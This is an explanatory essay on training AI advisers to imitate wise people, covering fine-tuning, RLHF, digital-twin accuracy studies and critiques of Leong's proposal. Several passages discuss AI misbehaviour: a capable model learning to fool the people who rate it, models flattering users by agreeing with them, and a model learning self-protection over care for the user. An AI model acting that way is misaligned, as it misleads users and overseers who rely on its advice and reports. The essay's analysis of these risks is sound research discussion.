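# Collecting imitation data from living wise people: targeted questions, written-out reasoning and reconsidered contradictions

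## How an AI is trained to answer as a particular person would

Imitation learning trains an AI system to produce what a person would say or do, using examples from that person. A language model trained this way is meant to answer new questions as one particular person, the subject, would have answered them. Trainers can use everything the subject has already written or said, which is all they have if the subject is dead. A living, willing subject can also answer questions that the trainers choose. Chris Leong's 2024 essay *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* proposes using that opportunity to build AI advisers that imitate wise people. The proposal is only a few lines long, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other people doing other tasks.

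### Base models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular person's voice. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both.

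Companies rarely publish the whole sequence of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then on long documents. For the 32-billion-weight version, the whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 of those days. Nobody would repeat that for each person being imitated, so any practical scheme has to share one base model among all of them.

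Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To imitate a person, the trainers pair each question $x$ with the answer $y$ that the person gave, and adjust the weights to reduce this sum:

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to the words the person used. The question serves only as context, so its tokens are left out of the sum. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which describes a system for rewriting AI-edited prose in a user's own style, explains that counting the input would train the model to produce the machine-like text it is supposed to change. With interview data, counting the questions would train the model to sound like the interviewer.

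Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the trainers with a complete new copy of the model for each person. An adapter avoids this. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, in which the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

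where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, $r$ is the narrow dimension they share, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the addition counts. A square table with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. With $r = 16$, the two thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers between them, less than one per cent as many. On GPT-3, the largest model that the *LoRA* paper considered, the method could cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

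An adapter is small, but it probably has enough capacity to capture how one person answers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size that developers normally use after base training, provided the experimenters got a few details right. Adapters fell behind only on very large datasets, which no one person will produce in interviews.

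A model can also imitate someone without being trained to. The developer pastes the person's earlier answers into the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds, and instructs the model to reply as that person. Researchers call a model set up in either way a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin's task as answering new questions as the individual would, and adds that every twin is a lossy representation because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

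### Imitation and training on ratings

Most commercial assistants owe their manner to a different kind of training, in which people judge answers instead of supplying them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates two answers to the same query and a human annotator picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r$. The fit normally assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

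$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

so that a one-point lead in score corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The two methods can produce different models even when they draw on the same person. If she chooses between pairs of machine-written answers, training on her choices moves the model towards answers she approves of, which may well be more fluent or more flattering than anything she would say herself. Training on her own answers moves the model towards what she says, including her hesitations and blind spots. With imitation, the trainers can also check the model's answer by asking her the same question and comparing.

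In practice, developers combine the methods. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned their base model on example answers, then trained it on preferences between answers, then used reinforcement learning. Leong would prefer not to use reinforcement learning on an imitation model at all, but acknowledges that this might not be possible.

### Where the proposal comes from

Leong wrote the essay for a competition with $25,000 in prizes. Cotton-Barratt announced it in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, together with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He reasoned that AI will automate more and more kinds of thinking, and that people make better choices when they can draw on deep and wise thinking. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the contest had 90 entries and Leong won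 the third-largest prize, $4,000. AI Impacts (2024) published the essay that October.

Leong's submitted version argued mainly for imitation. After feedback from the judges, he split it in two and toned down that argument, so the published text compares imitation with three other ways of making an AI wise. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, found the comparison more valuable than the case for imitation and was not persuaded that imitation is the best approach. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, had nominated the entry for a top prize and praised its weighing of rival proposals. The text is a set of bullet points and reports no experiment, and Leong calls his own assessments "hot-takes".

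Leong's draft recipe for training runs from the general to the individual:

1. Train a model on internet text.
2. Fine-tune it on clean data, so that it stops occasionally producing rubbish.
3. Fine-tune it on the kinds of output wanted, such as articles and chat logs, even if the quality is low.
4. Fine-tune it on high-quality material, such as published philosophy essays and conversations in which people seriously try to answer the question.
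5. Fine-tune it on the data from everyone the project has identified as wise.
6. Make a separate fine-tune or adapter for each wise individual.

He says he does not know enough about training frontier models to judge whether the plan is good, but its outline is fairly conventional. The early steps move from bulk text to selected text, as Ettinger and colleagues did, and a project could skip the most expensive step by starting from the base models they released. The last two steps closely resemble a comparison method in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), which trains one common adapter on all users and then uses it as the starting point for each user's own adapter. That order makes sense when each person supplies little data, because the common adapter can learn what the subjects share and each subject's examples can then teach the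 differences.

Leong worries that step 5 could bring back the unserious material that step 4 had pushed out, because wise people also make small talk. He suggests starting each training text with a label, such as "serious discussion", and supplying the same label when someone consults the finished model.

A dead philosopher's collected works could go through all six steps. But Leong suspects that sufficient accuracy may be attainable only with people who are alive and willing to take part, and he lists what their participation makes possible:

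- Trainers can collect their responses to the kinds of question the project cares about.
- Trainers can look for cases where the model is especially unsure what they would say, and ask them those.
- Trainers can ask them to look again at places where their thinking seems contradictory.
- Trainers can ask them to write out reasoning so basic that they would normally skip it.
- They can use wise AI themselves, become wiser, and so become better people to imitate.

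### An invented subject

Take as an example a retired judge who, like all her answers here, is invented. She has published essays on when a lawyer or doctor may break confidentiality, and she has agreed to answer questions for twenty hours.

Twenty hours of sessions is a lot to ask of the judge, but it yields very little text for training a model. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and got transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. At that rate, the judge's sessions would produce about 65,000 words, the length of a short book. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on tens of millions of times as much text. Her sessions can add what is particular to her, but the model must already have nearly everything else it needs, from English grammar to the law of evidence.

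### How to score an imitation

In the basic test, the trainers hold out some of the subject's answers from the training data and have the model predict them. If the questions offer fixed options, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most probable option is the one the subject chose.

Log loss, unlike accuracy, takes into account how confident the model was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the subject's actual answer, averaged over the questions, so lower is better. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the loss is 0.32 if the model assigned her answer a probability of 0.8, 1 if it assigned 0.5, and 4.3 if it assigned 0.05. Confident mistakes therefore increase the average a lot.

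Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the judge's essays discuss only living clients, and a held-out question is whether a lawyer may reveal a dead client's secret to the client's daughter. The judge answers that the lawyer should stay silent. Before fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to telling the daughter, 0.35 to asking a court and 0.20 to silence. Afterwards, it assigns them 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively. Its top choice is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on this question falls from 2.3 bits to 1.5.

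Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with real people in *From Retrieval to Weights*. For each of 150 people, they trained an adapter on the web pages that person had visited, then tested whether the adapted model could predict the person's answers to 36 general-knowledge questions. On their main scoring method, log loss improved by 0.079 nats (about 0.11 bits), but accuracy did not improve. The adapters made the correct option more probable when the participant had chosen it, but made the participant's mistakes less probable. They had taught the model facts, which improved its predictions on average because people often know the facts. Log loss can therefore improve without the model becoming more like the person it is meant to imitate.

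Testing an adapter on other people's data helps to separate the two effects. Wigbels and colleagues measured how well each adapter predicted unseen pages from its owner's browsing history and pages from other participants' histories. The gain over the base model was 0.380 nats per token on the owner's pages and 0.107 lower on other people's, so a little over a quarter of the gain was personal. In the equivalent test for the judge, her own adapter would have to predict her better than the common adapter from step 5, which models wise people in general.

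People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, which complicates any score. Response stability is how often a person's answer stays the same. If the judge would repeat only eight in ten of her own answers, it seems harsh to expect the model to match all ten. Park and colleagues therefore defined normalised accuracy as the model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers, divided by that person's accuracy in repeating them.

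Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, supply a worked case. They put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over three sessions and held back 88 of them as a test. Two weeks after the third session they asked those 88 again. A language model that had each person's other answers in its prompt scored 71.7% on the test. The people themselves, measured against their own earlier answers, scored 81.7%. Normalised accuracy is then

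$$\frac{71.7}{81.7} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. That sounds close to a perfect copy, but it needs careful reading. To begin with, the model was not simply "right" 71.7% of the time, because questions on a numerical scale earned partial credit: a prediction of 4 on a five-point scale, where the person had said 5, scored 0.75. Partial credit also flatters guesswork, and random answers scored 59.2%. Measured from that floor, the model covered 12.5 of the 22.5 points between guessing and the people's own consistency, which is about 56%.

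Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose that on each of a set of close questions, the judge gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, as if at random. Two of her answers to the same question will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118% (80 ÷ 68). Park and colleagues, who had committed in advance to reporting the normalised figure, now give raw accuracy in their main text alongside the participants' own consistency (79.5% on their main survey), and say this is clearer. Reporting both figures is better because readers can calculate the ratio from them but can't work backwards from the ratio alone.

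Studies like these average results across a thousand or more people, but a project that imitates the judge has only her answers. At six minutes a question, she can answer 200 questions in her twenty hours. If the trainers hold out 40 of them and the model gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a good imitation from a mediocre one. Halving the margin would take 160 held-out questions. Asking her each of those twice, to measure how consistent her answers are, would take 32 hours.

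## Four views of where the training data should come from

Collecting 200 answers would take twenty hours of the judge's time, so there should be a clear reason for collecting them. Leong thinks that answers from living people are worth the effort. Some other writers would train on what people have already written and done, and others would not copy individuals at all. Some critics say that imitation does not capture how a person learns. Few of these writers were replying to Leong, and most were writing about AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to the judge takes some interpretation.

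### Asking living people

Leong fears that fine-tuning a language model hard on wisdom could produce a model that works against its users. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, and a capable model may learn to score well by fooling the people who do the scoring. Imitation appeals to him partly because fooling them about what the judge would say would do less damage than fooling them about the world, since they may act on a false belief about the world.

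The contrast is weaker than it looks, because people would consult an imitation of the judge to act on her advice. If they trust her, a false belief about what she would say soon becomes a false belief about what to do. The stronger part of the argument is that trainers can check an imitation quickly. Suppose the model predicts that the judge would let a doctor warn a patient's sister about a hereditary disease against the patient's wishes. The trainers can call the judge and find out the same day. Finding out whether the advice is wise might take years and could split a family. When collecting training data, it is also easier to record what someone said than to establish the best course in a complicated situation.

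*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, lends this some support. It considers training schemes in which one AI system helps to train another, and rates the second system's ability and incentive to exploit weaknesses in the first. Many schemes were rated high risk, but imitation, which the table lists as behavioural cloning, was rated low to medium. These ratings are subjective judgements, as the text says.

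Leong's other main reason for copying whole people is that one person's outlook is consistent. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but a reader who combined the two might do badly at both, because what is wise on one path can be foolish on the other. Committing to one path also has value, since someone who devotes themselves to either programming or art may do better than someone who tries to do some of each. A model that averages many people's advice could lose both the consistency and the commitment. Leong concedes that sceptics will call even the wisest people very inconsistent, which is presumably why he wants to ask them about their contradictions.

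A person also has a sense of when each of their principles applies. The judge believes that lawyers should keep secrets and that people in danger should get a warning. A project would want to learn how she decides between these principles in a particular case, since anybody could write down the principles. A model that imitates her might pick this up from enough cases. When two imitated advisers disagree, Leong would have them argue and see whose principle fits the situation better.

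He also expects imitations to cope well with unfamiliar situations. Choosing whom to imitate includes choosing how that person notices that the old rules no longer cover a situation, and how they reason from there. People make up new principles as they go, and he thinks imitations of them would do the same. Consulting several imitations would limit the harm if one of them handled a new situation badly.

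None of this strictly requires the subject to be alive, but a living subject can fill gaps. One question to the judge would settle what her essays leave open about a dead client's secrets. But the project then depends on other people's consent. The wisest people may refuse to take part, and he admits that the power of the method depends hugely on who agrees.

By May 2025, when Leong began a weekly series of posts about wise AI, he no longer defined his research by imitation, though he still considered it a particularly promising approach. He had become interested in wise AI advisers of any kind and wanted people to try many approaches, because he thought it would be arrogant to settle on one without much more investigation. He had also come to think that people should do theoretical and practical work at the same time, since those who only theorise can miss obstacles that would make the project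 fail.

### Using the record and observed behaviour

Using the record, meaning everything the subject has already written or said, requires no further work from the subject. The record can also be far larger than anything an interviewer could collect. If the judge wrote 30 rulings a year for 20 years, at 5,000 words each, her rulings total three million words. Her interviews would add about two per cent.

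Using the record also allows trainers to imitate the dead, who include most of the people history remembers as wise. Leong himself points out that many of them left large amounts of material. Trainers can hold back part of it to test the imitation. A project limited to living volunteers must choose from a much smaller group, whose members will differ from other wise people at least in having the time and inclination to take part.

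Perhaps the best reason to prefer the record is that nobody produced it for an AI project. The judge's rulings decided real cases, and a higher court could have overturned them. Her answer to an interviewer's question about an imaginary patient affects nobody, and she may be thinking about how it will sound. The project's payments also can't have influenced a ruling she wrote fifteen years ago. Leong accepts that paying people for training data might push them towards the answers the project wants. He thinks this is a smaller problem than with paid raters, because the project pays its subjects to be themselves, while raters are paid to apply the company's idea of a good answer.

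Observed behaviour, such as the web histories that Wigbels and colleagues used, doesn't rely on the subject's words at all. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why behaviour might be the better evidence. It describes two theories of what people do when they explain a decision. In the first, people can observe some of their own thinking and report it. In the second, whose supporters call the mind "flat", there is no hidden chain of reasons to observe. In this view, people see what they have chosen and work backwards to a plausible explanation. Such explanations are useful, partly because they constrain what a person does next, but they may often be wrong. Johnson and colleagues do not choose between the theories. If the second is right, the judge's rulings, rather than her explanations of them, show how she decides.

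Rudolf Laine, whose essays won the largest prize in the competition that Leong entered, gives a broader defence of written sources. In AI Impacts' summary, he argues that a lot of wisdom comes from "amortised optimisation", which means solving a problem by applying past data and computation instead of searching through the alternatives on the spot. Human groups do this with customs and books, which store the results of many earlier attempts. On this account, old texts hold more than their authors' opinions, because later generations have kept what worked.

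David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, doubted that this sorting can be trusted. Many ideas survive because they spread easily, not because they help the people who hold them, and following an inherited practice without knowing its purpose can be very unwise. An interviewer can ask a wise person why she follows a rule and whether she would still follow it if that reason no longer applied, but a reader can learn this from a book only if the author thought to include it.

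The record has gaps of this sort wherever the subject saw no need to write. Testing the model on a held-back part of the record won't reveal them, because that part also covers only questions the subject chose to discuss. Leong suggests two ways to fill the gaps for historical figures. Trainers could ask an expert to guess what the person would have said about the questions that interest the project. They could also train a separate model for each main interpretation of a thinker when scholars disagree. Both seem sensible, but the model would then imitate what a scholar believes a thinker such as Confucius would say, without the thinker being able to correct it.

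Published writing avoids the interviewer's influence, but it is still shaped by the readers it was written for. The judge knew that lawyers would look for flaws in her rulings, so they may give the grounds that would survive an appeal and leave out the ones that persuaded her.

### Training on ratings, principles or skills

Many people who want wiser AI see no reason to copy anyone in particular. Leong's verdicts on imitation and its three rivals come out roughly like this:

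| Approach | How capable | How practical | Risk that the model learns to fool people | Coherence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating wise people | Depends on who takes part | Training is easy, but good enough data may be hard to get | Lower than for other targets | Probably good |
| Human examples and ratings | Very powerful | Very practical, the standard method | High | Quite poor |
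| Principles of wisdom | Powerful if complete, much weaker if partial | A team would probably never finish | Lower than with ratings, but people must still rate the results | The best, if complete |
| A fixed stock of sayings and anecdotes | Weak | Very practical | Limited, because the model only selects | Poor |

The collection of sayings matters least here. A model would choose which old advice to show someone facing a decision but give little help applying it.

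**Ratings** are the most likely alternative to be more powerful than imitation. Imitation trains a model to give answers as good as the judge's. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so a model trained on her ratings might end up giving better advice than she does. Developers also have plenty of experience training models on ratings.

Leong thinks wisdom is an especially bad thing to train this way. He appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people or models aim at it. Raters disagree about what is wise, bring in assumptions without noticing, and would need to watch advice play out in many situations over a long time before they could judge it. Users who ask questions that call for wisdom tend to reveal what they already think, so the model can learn to agree with them. Raters can also approve an answer for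 a meaning that other readers won't see. In Leong's example, Adam rates advice as wise because he takes it one way, but Bob reasonably takes it another way and does something foolish. A project that trusts no single rater also needs many of them, and their combined opinions may be inconsistent.

Supporters of ratings reply that merging many people's views might help a model to generalise, because it would depend less on any one person's quirks. Leong allows that this is debatable. They add that developers can use safeguards, such as a second model that checks for flattery and manipulation, and can keep collecting new ratings as the model changes, so that tricks that fooled raters earlier get low scores once raters see through them. Leong lists several safeguards himself, but his best suggestion is to combine them all and hope they work.

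The most awkward objection for Leong is that imitation needs a rating too. Somebody has to decide that the judge is wise before anyone can imitate her, and every objection he makes to raters applies to that decision. He answers that the choice is at least public. People can see whose advice a model imitates and argue about it, and another project can pick other people, whereas few users will ever learn who rated an assistant's answers. He is right that this makes the choice more accountable, but it doesn't make the choice any more likely to be correct.

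**Written principles** avoid singling anyone out. Leong objects that nobody can write the right ones. Wisdom takes so many forms that he thinks a team would struggle even with fifty years, because each generation of research would expose large blind spots in the last. A partial list would have blind spots too. People would still have to rate how well the model followed the list, which brings back the problems with ratings.

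Anthropic has tried a version that does not depend on finishing the list. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that it uses to train Claude, its family of AI models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare clear rules with good judgement as ways of guiding a model, and generally favour judgement. Rules are predictable and violations are easy to spot, but rules fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. They may also teach the wrong lesson. If trainers made Claude always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that wouldn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave accordingly elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company gave up an earlier constitution of standalone principles for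 similar reasons. The new one gives reasons, which Anthropic hopes a model can understand and apply to cases that nobody listed.

Askell and Carlsmith use words like "wisdom" and "goodness" in their ordinary sense rather than defining them first, which partly answers Leong. They ask for an agent that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible and open-minded. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, identifies this with Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Askell and Carlsmith also treat ethics as a subject still under investigation, in which Claude might eventually understand more than the people who trained it, something that could not be expected of a faithful copy of the judge.

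Mistakes are harder to find with this approach, however. The judge can say when an imitation of her gets her wrong, but no one person's answer settles whether Claude has misjudged what care for a grieving user requires. Askell and Carlsmith themselves hope that Claude will not be limited to their opinions. They acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate, and they keep a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

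Johnson and colleagues, a group of eleven psychologists and computer scientists that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, would train **skills**. They see wisdom as a way of handling problems that no formula can solve. People have plenty of rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost." Wise people manage these rules well by noticing when they don't know enough, looking for other points of view, and working out whether this situation is really like the last one. In one of the examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history than she does.

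Copying decisions might miss all of that. Training usually scores a model's output and not how the model reached it, so a model could emulate a wise person's decisions without being wise. A model trained to imitate the judge might learn that she nearly always tells doctors to keep a secret, but not what makes her say that she needs to hear from a psychiatrist first. It would then go wrong in the cases where people most need her advice.

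Johnson and colleagues suggest two ways to train the skill directly. Developers could teach a model to recognise when a strategy such as humility is called for, and then teach it to use that strategy. Or they could have the model state its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when both are right. Gabriel Recchia's entry in the essay competition, which AI Impacts also summarises, proposes training models on collections of examples that exercise their ability to detect errors, break down tasks and spot misleading statements. Linh Chi Nguyen liked the idea but noted that the essay didn't examine whether wisdom is a skill that more data can improve.

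This programme overlaps with Leong's. Someone has to say which strategy was right, and Johnson and colleagues mention what a wise human would do as one possible standard. A project that followed them would probably still ask the judge how she approached a case as well as what she decided, and Leong already proposes to collect reasoning that people would normally leave out. The two programmes differ over whom to ask. Johnson and colleagues reject the idea that wisdom belongs to a rare elite, arguing that most people are wise at some moments and foolish at others. If that is right, a project might do better to collect wise moments from many people than to collect everything from a few, though it would lose the single coherent outlook that Leong values.

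Oscar Delaney, another entrant, questioned whether anyone should make AI wise. He thinks wisdom is mostly intuitive, so others have to accept a wise judgement on trust. He argues that early powerful AI systems should give reasons that people can check. An imitation that reproduced the judge's hunches without her reasons is clearly what he wants to avoid. One that also reproduced her reasons might satisfy him, if those were her actual reasons.

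### Whether a copy can learn

On all the arguments so far, a good enough imitation would be worth having. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, thinks that even a successful imitation can leave out something essential, because it can capture a snapshot of a person but not how that person learns and works things out over weeks and months.

Byrnes made the objection in a discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Alignment Proposal*. Wyeth's plan starts with a trusted person who takes carefully filtered advice from a slightly smarter AI. Trainers record what the pair do together and train a successor to imitate them. The successor then takes over the person's role, and the process repeats. Wyeth chose to train the successor by imitation because he accepts an argument by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that imitation is probably safe even for very powerful systems. Byrnes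 replied that every round would lose the ability to learn, because a trained imitation of a person doesn't keep learning as the person does.

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. Most current language models lack it. If someone explains a subject to a model in one conversation, the model will not remember the explanation in the next. Developers can give a model notes to consult, but Byrnes does not count that as continual learning. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* he observes that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. The expert has spent twenty years acquiring concepts, each of which depends on earlier ones.

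Byrnes's argument uses a program that learns to play an Atari game by trial and error, changing its own weights as it improves. Suppose a language-model-style network is trained on the program's moves over a million steps of this learning, until it can predict the next move. The trainers then freeze the network's weights and have it continue as the program would have. The network would have to work out how a million further updates would change the program's weights, without changing its own. Byrnes grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this. He thinks no practical one can, and that the only realistic way to find out where a learning process leads is to run it.

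He applies the same reasoning to a person he calls Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of introductory mathematics, because it has seen plenty of people who know introductory mathematics, but it cannot imitate Joe spending years building a field that is missing from its training data. As a test, he imagines developers removing all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting textbooks on the subject into its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on them, though nobody has run the experiment.

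One commenter doubted the prediction because a model can write notes to itself as it reasons. It might put a new idea into words that suit it, read them back, and use them to reach the next idea. Byrnes replied that the model would read those notes with the same fixed weights it had when it failed to understand the textbook. The commenter thought enough training in writing useful notes might overcome this, and neither persuaded the other.

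Wyeth argued instead that because people learn, a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. If today's imitations don't, in his view, it is because engineers lack the skill to build ones that do. He agreed with Byrnes that notes in a prompt would probably not be enough. He had in mind a model that keeps updating its weights to change as the person would. He guessed that fairly small additions to present methods, such as periodic fine-tuning, might be enough.

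Byrnes objected that once a model keeps learning by some method of its own, the argument that imitation is safe no longer covers it. He imagines a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps improving by trying to score more points, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth replied that imitation would remain the goal throughout the further learning, so the model need not pursue points or anything else. That would answer the objection if engineers could build such a model, but the two disagree about whether they can. Wyeth later came to doubt his wider plan for an unrelated reason, the difficulty of limiting how much computation an AI adviser uses to produce its suggestions.

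For an adviser modelled on the judge, a snapshot might be good enough. People would mostly ask it about the kinds of problems she already understands, and Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a person's present knowledge. His objection is stronger against Leong's claim that imitations will invent new principles as people do. A good copy may be able to come up with a principle that the judge could work out during a conversation, but probably not one that would take her a year of reading and argument. New technology may well raise problems that require that much work.

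A living subject offers a way round this difficulty, though neither Byrnes nor Wyeth was considering that option. The judge herself can learn, perhaps with the help of wise AI, as Leong hopes, and the trainers can go back to her and update the model. *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay about highly personalised language models, describes a similar arrangement. The proposed model would emulate one user's values and preferences, ask that user well-chosen questions, and keep adjusting its weights as new text came in. The author rates the idea only as "possible". Such a model would always lag slightly behind the person and would stop developing when the person stopped answering.

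### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust a judgement that nobody can explain. Much of it is about facts, which researchers can test.

The most basic question is whether a person's answers predict their answers to new questions. Leong and the supporters of the record both need this to be true. If the judge's views on medical secrets do little to predict her views on a dead client's letters, then neither interviews nor archives will produce a useful copy, and training on principles or skills looks better. If her rulings alone predict her answers as well as interviews do, the project doesn't need to interview her.

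Interviews cost much more than archives, so their value also depends on whether targeting works. Finding the cases where the model's predictions are least certain is worth the effort only if 200 questions about them improve the model noticeably more than 200 random questions.

Johnson and colleagues leave open whether the reasons people give for a judgment are the ones that led them to it. If they are, written-out reasoning could teach a model how the judge thinks, except for her tacit knowledge, which she can use but not put into words. If she comes up with the reasons afterwards, the model will learn to give similar after-the-fact explanations. That might still improve its answers, but it would not show that the model reasons as she does.

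Leong's plan to raise contradictions with people assumes that second thoughts are better than first ones. The judge might find a distinction she had missed. But she might also drop a sound intuition because she can't defend it, or agree with whatever the interviewer seems to expect. Either would make her answers more consistent and her advice worse.

The views also differ on who should be asked. Leong would let each project choose people it considers wise, while Johnson and colleagues expect to find patches of wisdom almost everywhere. Which view is right depends on whether anyone can reliably identify wise people, and whether those people give better advice than a thoughtful neighbour would.

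## How closely models predict the individuals they imitate

Since 2024, researchers have tested on thousands of people whether a person's existing answers predict their new ones. They usually give a language model an interview or a long questionnaire and have it answer as that person. The participants were ordinary adults, not chosen for their wisdom, and most of the models saw a person's answers in the prompt rather than training on them. Even so, these are the closest tests anyone has run of what interviews add.

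Suppose a model predicts that the retired judge would let a doctor warn a patient's sister about a hereditary disease, and the judge says she would. The prediction may reflect something the model learned about her from the interviews, or only what most people, or most educated older women, would say. Interviews are worth collecting only if they make the model's predictions of her answers more accurate than predictions based on either group's usual answer.

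### Two-hour interviews against a demographic profile

Park and colleagues made this comparison with the 1,052 Americans they interviewed. Their AI interviewer followed the script of the American Voices Project, which asks people for their life story and their views on society, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality inventory, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

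For each participant, the researchers gave a language model one kind of information and had it predict the person's withheld answers. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Average error on personality traits (1–5 scale) | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
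| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| For comparison: the most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| For comparison: participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Models predicted people's survey answers more accurately from interviews than from demographics, with normalised accuracy of about 0.87 and 0.76 respectively. *Synthetic Personalities* quotes the study's earlier figures, 0.83 and 0.74, which the researchers obtained with GPT-4o, a much older model. The advantage of interviews therefore does not seem to depend on one model.

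The comparison with the most common answer is more informative than either ratio. A model that knew only demographics did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews closed half of the gap between that accuracy and the participants' own consistency, and interviews and surveys together closed two thirds of it.

Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled its own person more than it resembled a model given no personal information. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the uninformed model on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the uninformed model on 64% and with the person on 73%, so the extra data had clearly made them more individual.

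In the games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, no simulation predicted their choices appreciably better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how far they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This gives some support to those who distrust self-description, although the study did not test whether a record of past behaviour would have predicted these choices better.

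When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, survey accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth still provided about three quarters of the gain. Bullet-point summaries did nearly as well as full transcripts, at 68.7%, which suggests that the model relied more on what people said than on how they said it. Spending many of the judge's twenty hours on interviews about their life in general may therefore bring quickly diminishing returns, at least for predicting broad social attitudes.

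The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and survey answers, including their answers to the test questions. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best in the study. The same training with only demographics as input reached 62.2%. The training is roughly the fifth step of Leong's recipe, in which a model learns from a whole group before anyone adapts it to an individual. It worked only when the model had detailed information about each person.

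Three of the authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### The same people, new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports a much less encouraging result for participants in Twin-2K-500. Toubia and colleagues had questioned each of them for an average of 2.4 hours about personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other topics. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited them back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each participant's twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers in its prompt, and it took the same studies.

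Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, as in the original Twin-2K-500 test. They calculated correlation across participants for each outcome, to show whether people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
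| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
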